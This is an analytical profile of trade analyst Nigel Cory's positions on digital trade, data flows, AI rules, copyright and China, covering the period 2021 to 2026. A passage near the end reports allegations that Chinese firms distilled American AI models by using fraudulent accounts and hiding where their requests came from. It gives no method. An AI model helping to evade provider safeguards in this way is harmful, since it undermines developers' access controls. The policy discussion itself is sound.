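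It doesn't answer the complaint that blocking orders hit the wrong sites. Unrelated websites often share an IP address, so blocking the address blocks them all. In August 2022, Austrian internet providers carrying out a copyright order blocked IP addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a network company, and thousands of lawful sites became unreachable along with the piracy sites. Courts can reduce the risk by ordering blocks on domain names instead and by letting affected sites appeal quickly, though an appeal can't begin until someone notices the mistake.

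Public Knowledge, a digital rights group in Washington, has opposed website blocking since the fight over the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill that Congress dropped in 2012 after mass protests. The group saw blocking as a threat to lawful speech and to the internet's technical workings. According to ITIF's summary of his May 2024 reply to the group, Cory told Congress to treat SOPA as "a relic of the past" and look at the evidence that other countries had gathered since. He has a point that a decade of court orders abroad is better evidence than predictions from 2012, but that evidence also includes the Austrian case.

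### The United States changes sides at the WTO

In 2021 Cory wanted the United States to refuse any WTO agreement on electronic commerce that didn't protect cross-border data flows and ban requirements to store data locally. In October 2023 the US Trade Representative withdrew its support for both rules, and for a proposed ban on forcing companies to hand over source code, but stayed in the talks.

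USTR said that many countries, including the United States, were still working out how to regulate data and source code, and that it didn't want trade rules to prejudge the result. Congress was then debating bills on privacy, competition and AI, and Katherine Tai, who led USTR, thought her negotiators shouldn't settle these issues in trade talks before Congress did. Baltzan, by then a senior adviser at USTR, had warned in her written answers to the senators in 2020 that free data flows combined with a ban on localization risked "having all the data end up in China".

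The source-code rule caused the sharpest argument because it could affect AI. The version in the 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars a government from demanding a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling software in the country. A regulator or court can still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action.

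Suppose a bank buys foreign software that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. If rejected applicants complain of racial bias, a regulator can open an investigation and demand the code. Critics of the rule, including the campaign group Public Citizen and Senator Elizabeth Warren, were more worried about inspections before anyone complains. A government might want to inspect every such system before banks may use it, but it is unclear whether a routine check counts as a "specific" inspection. A company could cite that uncertainty to resist the check, or its home government could bring a trade complaint.

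Supporters of the rule reply that regulators can learn more by testing a system than by reading its code. This is often true of modern AI, whose behaviour depends heavily on its training data and the numerical settings it learns from that data. But when testing isn't enough, a regulator may need to see how the system works. The EU restricts demands for source code in its trade agreements with Japan and Britain, but its AI Act lets authorities request the code of a high-risk system if testing has proved insufficient. This suggests that the critics had found a gap in the wording, and that USTR could have asked for a wider exception instead of dropping the rule.

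Cory rejected Tai's justification in December 2023. ITIF summarises his complaint as a "concerning disregard for the usual boundaries" between domestic debates and the government's work abroad. On this view, American negotiators should keep defending American exporters while Congress argues about regulation. But signing a trade commitment before Congress has decided limits what it can do later, because other countries can retaliate if a new law breaks the commitment.

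The withdrawal gave the United States less freedom than USTR implied, because the country had already accepted all three rules in its agreement with Mexico and Canada. The country also gave up influence over others that hadn't chosen a side. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who had taken part in the 2020 hearing, said the withdrawal left a vacuum for China to fill. Opposition also came from outside business. In February 2024 ITIF joined civil rights and civil liberties groups in a letter urging the Biden administration to support an open internet while leaving room for rules on privacy and equity.

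The administration didn't change course. The text that WTO negotiators settled on in July 2024 contained none of the three rules, and the United States still declined to endorse it. Donald Trump's second administration has pursued similar aims by pressuring countries one at a time. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 lists foreign limits on data flows among the practices to which the United States might respond with tariffs. In an agreement that October, Malaysia promised to let data move across borders for business purposes and not to demand source code from American companies as a condition of operating there.

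Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has prohibited or limited deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large sets of Americans' health, financial, location and other sensitive data. Cory had been sceptical when the Biden administration began work on the policy. In April 2024 he accepted that national security could justify limits, but wrote that if China was turning American data into a weapon, "we need to see the evidence".

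## His turn to AI and his work since leaving ITIF

Cory took up AI gradually, as one more product that depends on data. One example in his 2017 report on data barriers was Watson, an AI system that IBM was then selling to hospitals and other businesses. By 2024 governments were writing rules for AI itself, and some applied to the cloud companies whose access to foreign markets he had spent years defending.

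### Reporting on foreign AI training

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require them to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. They would have to name the customer and disclose the training run, and the department could ask for more.

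Cory objected to the rule that April in ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). He feared it would become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting". European governments had already cited the CLOUD Act's reach over data held abroad as a reason to favour local suppliers. A foreign carmaker training a model on confidential designs might likewise prefer a cloud company that didn't report to Washington. Cory added that providers generally can't see what customers do on their machines, and that the people the government most wanted to find would use stolen cards, shell companies or someone else's verified account.

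He was less persuasive about the threshold. The duty to report would begin above a certain amount of computing, and Cory thought this treated every customer above the threshold as a suspect. But American banks report large cash transactions without accusing the customers of anything. His better point was that AI keeps changing, so a threshold that catches the dangerous models one year may miss them the next. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) instead suggested ways to make the rules effective. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the AI reports.

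Cory was also writing about technical standards, the shared specifications that let one company's products work with another's. ITIF summarizes two of his articles from July 2024. In one, he defended American participation in RISC-V, an open design for computer chips that some politicians wanted to restrict because of China's influence on it. He thought keeping American firms out could hurt innovation at home and help China. In the other, he called the Biden administration's push for quantum technology standards premature, because private companies normally lead such work.

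ITIF's list of his recent publications includes nothing on catastrophic AI risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### From think tank to consultancy

In August 2024 Cory moved to what was then Crowell & Moring International. The firm advises companies and trade associations on trade policy and their dealings with governments, so he now works for paying clients and also writes for the public. He is also a nonresident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research, a think tank.

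Cory's interests have been harder to judge since he left ITIF. ITIF publishes the names of its larger donors, but Cory didn't name any of his firm's clients in his 2026 testimonies. When a member of the US-China Commission asked him in April how Congress should deal with Chinese copying of American AI models, he passed on the views of "a frontier lab" (a company building the most advanced models) that he had spoken to that week. He didn't name the lab or say whether it was a client. Its advice may have been good, but a reader can't tell whether he was reporting research or representing somebody.

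### Innovation and the size of the market

On 13 January 2026 Cory told a House trade subcommittee that foreign barriers to digital trade reduce innovation in the United States, and called them "a tax on scale". Software costs a lot to develop and very little to deliver to one more customer, so companies depend on selling it in many countries. Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop and would earn $15 million in each of ten countries, for a profit of $50 million. If four of those countries shut it out, it would lose $10 million, and a company that expected this wouldn't develop it.

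The mechanism is sound, but he didn't estimate how many products fail to appear because of it. His figures show only that the sector is large. The United States exported $730 billion of digitally delivered services in 2024, with a surplus of $282 billion. In a paragraph about technology companies, he wrote that "the sector" had funded $672.9 billion of research and development in 2022, or 76 per cent of the national total. That figure covers all American business, including drug companies and carmakers. The five technology companies he named spent $229 billion in the year to April 2024, roughly a third as much. Companies can also pay their export earnings to shareholders instead of putting them into research.

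Cory's second argument specific to AI was that a company improves its models more slowly if it has to keep each country's data separate, because the models learn from smaller and less varied collections. This is plausible for systems that detect payment fraud or read medical scans. It matters less for language models because, as Cory pointed out in April, developers first train them on publicly available text.

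### AI sovereignty

He also told the subcommittee that digital protectionism was "contagious" because when one large economy adopts a rule, others copy it, often in a stricter form. He included the EU's AI Act, platform laws and sovereign cloud schemes among the rules that others copy, and said that restrictive "AI sovereignty" would come next. **AI sovereignty** is a government's aim of controlling the data, computing, models or rules that AI in its country depends on. Cory expected governments to pursue it through requirements to store data locally, disclose how a model works or use a domestic cloud. He wanted Washington to presume that any compliance requirement unique to one country restricts trade unless it is clearly necessary and proportionate.

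The word "restrictive" leaves room for milder policies, such as paying for a national computing centre that anyone may supply. But much of the case for restrictive policies appears in Cory's own account of competition with China. He warned that Chinese cloud and AI companies offer discounts of 50 to 80 per cent in developing countries, which can then become locked into Chinese technology because switching costs so much. A government that accepts this warning has some reason to worry about being locked into American technology too. The risk isn't the same, since the United States has independent courts, but a decision in Washington can still cut off a foreign government's access to a service.

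Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, described this worry from China's side when he testified with Cory in April. He thought Beijing was reluctant to rely on American models partly because the United States could cut off access in a conflict (transcript, U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). He added that some major American companies run Chinese open models, whose files anyone can download, on their own systems to avoid sending their data to Alphabet or OpenAI. These companies want control over their data for ordinary commercial reasons rather than protectionist ones.

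Cory's economic argument also applies to other countries. If revenue from a large customer base funds innovation, an Indian or French AI company needs many customers too, and may never get enough while competing with established American firms. Protecting it could help, though many governments have protected companies that never became competitive. Small countries have a weaker case for building their own models, because few can afford the computing. A country that mainly fears losing access to foreign AI could keep an open model running on local machines while buying the better foreign service.

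### The ban on digital customs duties

Cory's most immediate request in January was for the United States to lead efforts to extend, ideally permanently, a WTO ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. A government may charge duty on a film on a disc, but since 1998 WTO members had agreed not to charge it on the same film when downloaded. Some developing countries dislike the ban because they lose revenue as trade moves online. Cory replied that the duties would be complicated to administer and would fall hardest on small firms.

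The ban expired on 30 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to renew it. Most members supported renewal but some blocked it, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Members disagreed over how long an extension should last, with the United States on one side, Bloomberg Government reported in *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA (2026) counts an earlier lapse after the failed Seattle conference of 1999, though some accounts call the 2026 lapse the first.

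The practical effect has probably been small so far. To charge duties, a customs service would have to find each transmission, value it and decide which country it came from. In July the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) described immediate charges as unlikely, for similar reasons. At the Cameroon meeting, 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade also agreed to start applying a separate agreement on electronic commerce that has its own ban on these duties, according to PwC (2026). The United States declined to endorse that agreement in 2024, and Cory wanted it to return to the talks. The expiry strengthens his case, because the agreement now protects part of what the wider ban used to cover.

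### Japan's draft code on AI and copyright

On 26 April 2026 Cory and Hodan Omaar of ITIF's Center for Data Innovation published *Japan's Draft AI IP Code Misses the Mark, Undermining US Alignment*, an article criticizing a draft code meant to let copyright owners find out how AI developers use their work. Under the draft, any company offering generative AI in Japan would outline how it built and trained its models, describe the types and sources of its training data, and keep records. It would also send the government an annual statement for a public register. A company could decline to follow part of the code, but would have to publicly explain why.

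Cory and Omaar's main objection was to a provision that asks a developer to determine whether the training data contains anything "identical or similar" to a given piece of generated content. They called this technically infeasible for the most advanced models, which learn statistical patterns from huge datasets and keep no detailed record of each item.

This conflates two questions. Nobody can reliably measure how much one drawing contributed to a particular output, but the provision, as they describe it, concerns only whether a similar drawing is in the training data. A developer that keeps the data can search it. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, released a tool that finds word-for-word matches between its language models' answers and their training text. Searching for similar images is harder and less exact, and a company that has deleted its data can't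 search at all. The requirement is therefore expensive and imperfect, but calling it "technically impossible" is too strong.

Copyright owners have a good reason to want the information. Japanese law generally lets developers train on copyrighted works without permission, unless this unreasonably harms the owner. An illustrator who finds an AI system producing near copies of her work can still sue over the copies, but she has to show that they derive from her work rather than resemble it by chance. The developer may be the only one who knows whether her drawings were in the training data.

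Cory and Omaar preferred two measures already in the draft: watermarking and similar tools for identifying AI output, and respect for robots.txt, a file site owners use to tell automated programs which parts of a website to leave alone. Respect for robots.txt helps an illustrator limit future collection from her own site, but it doesn't address past collection or copies that other people have posted.

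Their remaining objections are stronger. Under the draft, companies were to keep records for a period "within a reasonable range", which gives no clear end date. Detailed disclosure could also reveal trade secrets while owners learned little, since a list of the web addresses a program visited doesn't show which pages were kept after data cleaning. But they weakened their claim about the burden by predicting that companies would fill the register with excuses. A code that lets companies explain why they can't comply may be useless, but it doesn't require them to do what they can't.

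At ITIF, Cory had backed website blocking because copyright owners struggled to enforce their rights, but he gave their difficulties less weight in this article. The two positions are compatible, since a piracy site distributes copies and a model usually doesn't, but the article has oddly little on how an owner would prove a case. The code was a near-final draft when the article appeared.

### A shared store of robot data

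Four days later Cory testified to the US-China Commission. The vice chair, Michael Kuiken, said that the US government had "absolutely no data strategy whatsoever". Cory had made a similar but milder complaint that Commerce, State, Justice and other departments each handle part of data policy, and nobody is responsible for the whole. He wanted the White House to coordinate them.

His most original proposal concerned robots. In his written testimony, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Cory (2026) explained that developers can train language models on existing text, but someone has to operate robots to produce the data for training them. At one government centre in Hubei province, operators guide close to 100 humanoid robots through tasks such as folding clothes and wiping tables, hundreds of times a day. By December 2025, China had announced more than 40 such state-funded centres, and about two dozen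 were running. A national standard sets a common format so that companies can pool the data they collect.

Cory proposed a National Industrial Robotics Data Foundry in response. The ARM Institute, a manufacturing consortium with more than 450 members, would run it. A small gearbox maker that joined would keep the recordings from its robot arms on its own computers and train a model on them there. It would share only anonymized data or the model's weights, the numerical settings that hold what the model has learned. Other members would do the same, and each would benefit from more experience than it could gather alone. The government would pay for five to eight regional sites where small firms could use shared robots, and would help industry agree on a common data format.

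The plan addresses a real coordination problem, but leaves open the hardest part, which is getting American companies to share their data. According to Cory, Chinese companies released theirs partly because the state pressed them to. American companies could refuse, and those with the most data would gain the least from joining. Model weights can also reveal something about the data used to train them. Cory gave no cost for the programme, and his evidence of China's success is mostly a count of centres and recordings, which doesn't show that the robots work better.

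His testimony also gives a reason to doubt that China's data programmes are worth copying. China has set up more than 20 data exchanges, where companies are meant to trade data, but the trading is tiny compared with the size of the data industry the government reports. The first exchange, in Guiyang, handled less than 5 million yuan a year before its restructuring. Cory blamed the state's wish to control data, which discourages companies from trading it. A voluntary American programme would avoid that problem, which is probably the best argument for his version.

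He was less worried about technical standards. He told the commissioners that China had paid people for submitting proposals to international standards bodies, and that some went shopping in Switzerland the next day because they had already earned their money. But he thought Chinese influence was growing in fields such as robotics, where Chinese engineers have expertise. In 2024 he had objected when the US government got ahead of private companies on quantum standards. He now wanted it to bring robotics companies together, because he didn't think they would share data on their own.

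### Whether his view of China changed

Cory told the Commission that Chinese companies differ from American and European ones wherever they operate, because the Chinese state can demand their data in secret and no independent court can stop it. This appears at first to conflict with his long-standing claims that neither a server's location nor its owner's nationality is much of a guide to security.

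The claim about location is fairly sound. Officials in Beijing can still order a Chinese provider to retrieve Indonesian records it stores in Jakarta, so a local storage rule gives Indonesians little protection. Cory noted that an Alibaba manager had called India's plans for data localization "a big opportunity".

In *Technical and Legal Criteria for Assessing Cloud Trustworthiness* (April 2024), Cory criticized governments that judge a provider only by its nationality and ignore how the company "or its home country" affects trust. A buyer using such criteria would look at the provider's technical safeguards, whether its home government needs a warrant to access data, and whether the company may publish the demands it receives. Cory can therefore consistently distrust Chinese providers because of the laws they operate under, without treating foreign ownership as a fault in itself.

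But the two tests give the same result for China. He wrote in 2026 that no amount of spending on compliance could solve the problem, so a Chinese company would fail however well it behaved. Europeans who worry about the CLOUD Act also apply his legal test, although American providers have a much better answer for most purposes because they can point to warrants and published reports.

The larger change concerns proof that China was turning American data into a weapon, which Cory had asked for in April 2024 and still didn't have two years later. He wrote that public evidence couldn't settle whether Beijing deliberately gathers foreign data through its companies or is merely able to, and told the commissioners that what outsiders know about state access is "anecdotal". He called this lack of knowledge the biggest blind spot in the competition with China and asked the US government to investigate.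 He also cited the legal translator Jeremy Daum, who doubts that China's intelligence law was meant to make companies actively help gather information.

In 2024, however, Cory treated the lack of evidence as a reason for Washington to hold back. In 2026 he argued that the legal power to demand data was enough to justify action, because secret access would leave no public trace. That argument is reasonable, but he could have made it in 2024, when the same Chinese laws were in force. The 2024 restrictions would have burdened American companies, while the 2026 proposals would mostly steer foreign buyers away from their Chinese rivals. This doesn't make either position wrong, but he asked for more proof when the policy would burden American companies.

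Joseph Lin, who testified beside him, had no such doubts about China's intentions. Lin runs Twenty, a company that develops offensive cyber tools for the US government, so he has a commercial interest in the issue. In his written evidence in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Lin (2026) described a systematic effort by the Chinese state to turn data into intelligence and wartime advantage. He told the commissioners that phone records, locations and family details could together help China track or coerce American officials. He wanted national security controls on such data, sanctions on companies that help Chinese hackers, and continuous cyber operations against them.

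Lin and Cory were partly discussing different things. Lin's best evidence concerns hacking, including Chinese intrusions into American telecoms networks and infrastructure, while Cory was mainly discussing data that companies collect in the course of business. Evidence of hacking doesn't show how often Beijing uses that commercial data. Lin also cited leaked files from iSoon, a Chinese hacking contractor, as evidence of how the state works with private firms, but he too found it hard to say how well the whole system functions.

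Their remarks overlapped most on distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. American AI companies say that Chinese companies did it to theirs, and Cory said the Chinese companies had used fraudulent accounts and hidden the source of their requests. He had predicted much the same kind of evasion in his comments on the cloud rule. Lohn cautioned that researchers don't yet know how much distillation helps the company doing the copying. Cory wanted clearer legal permission for American companies to share information about these attacks with each other and with the government. Kuiken asked when the United States should conduct cyber operations against Chinese companies, and Lin replied that "the time should be now".

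Lin objects that purely defensive measures leave China no worse off, and Cory's proposals on distillation don't really answer that objection. But Lin's approach would hurt the companies Cory wants to help. They ask foreign customers to trust them because American law limits what their government can do, and a campaign of hacking foreign companies would make that claim harder to believe.
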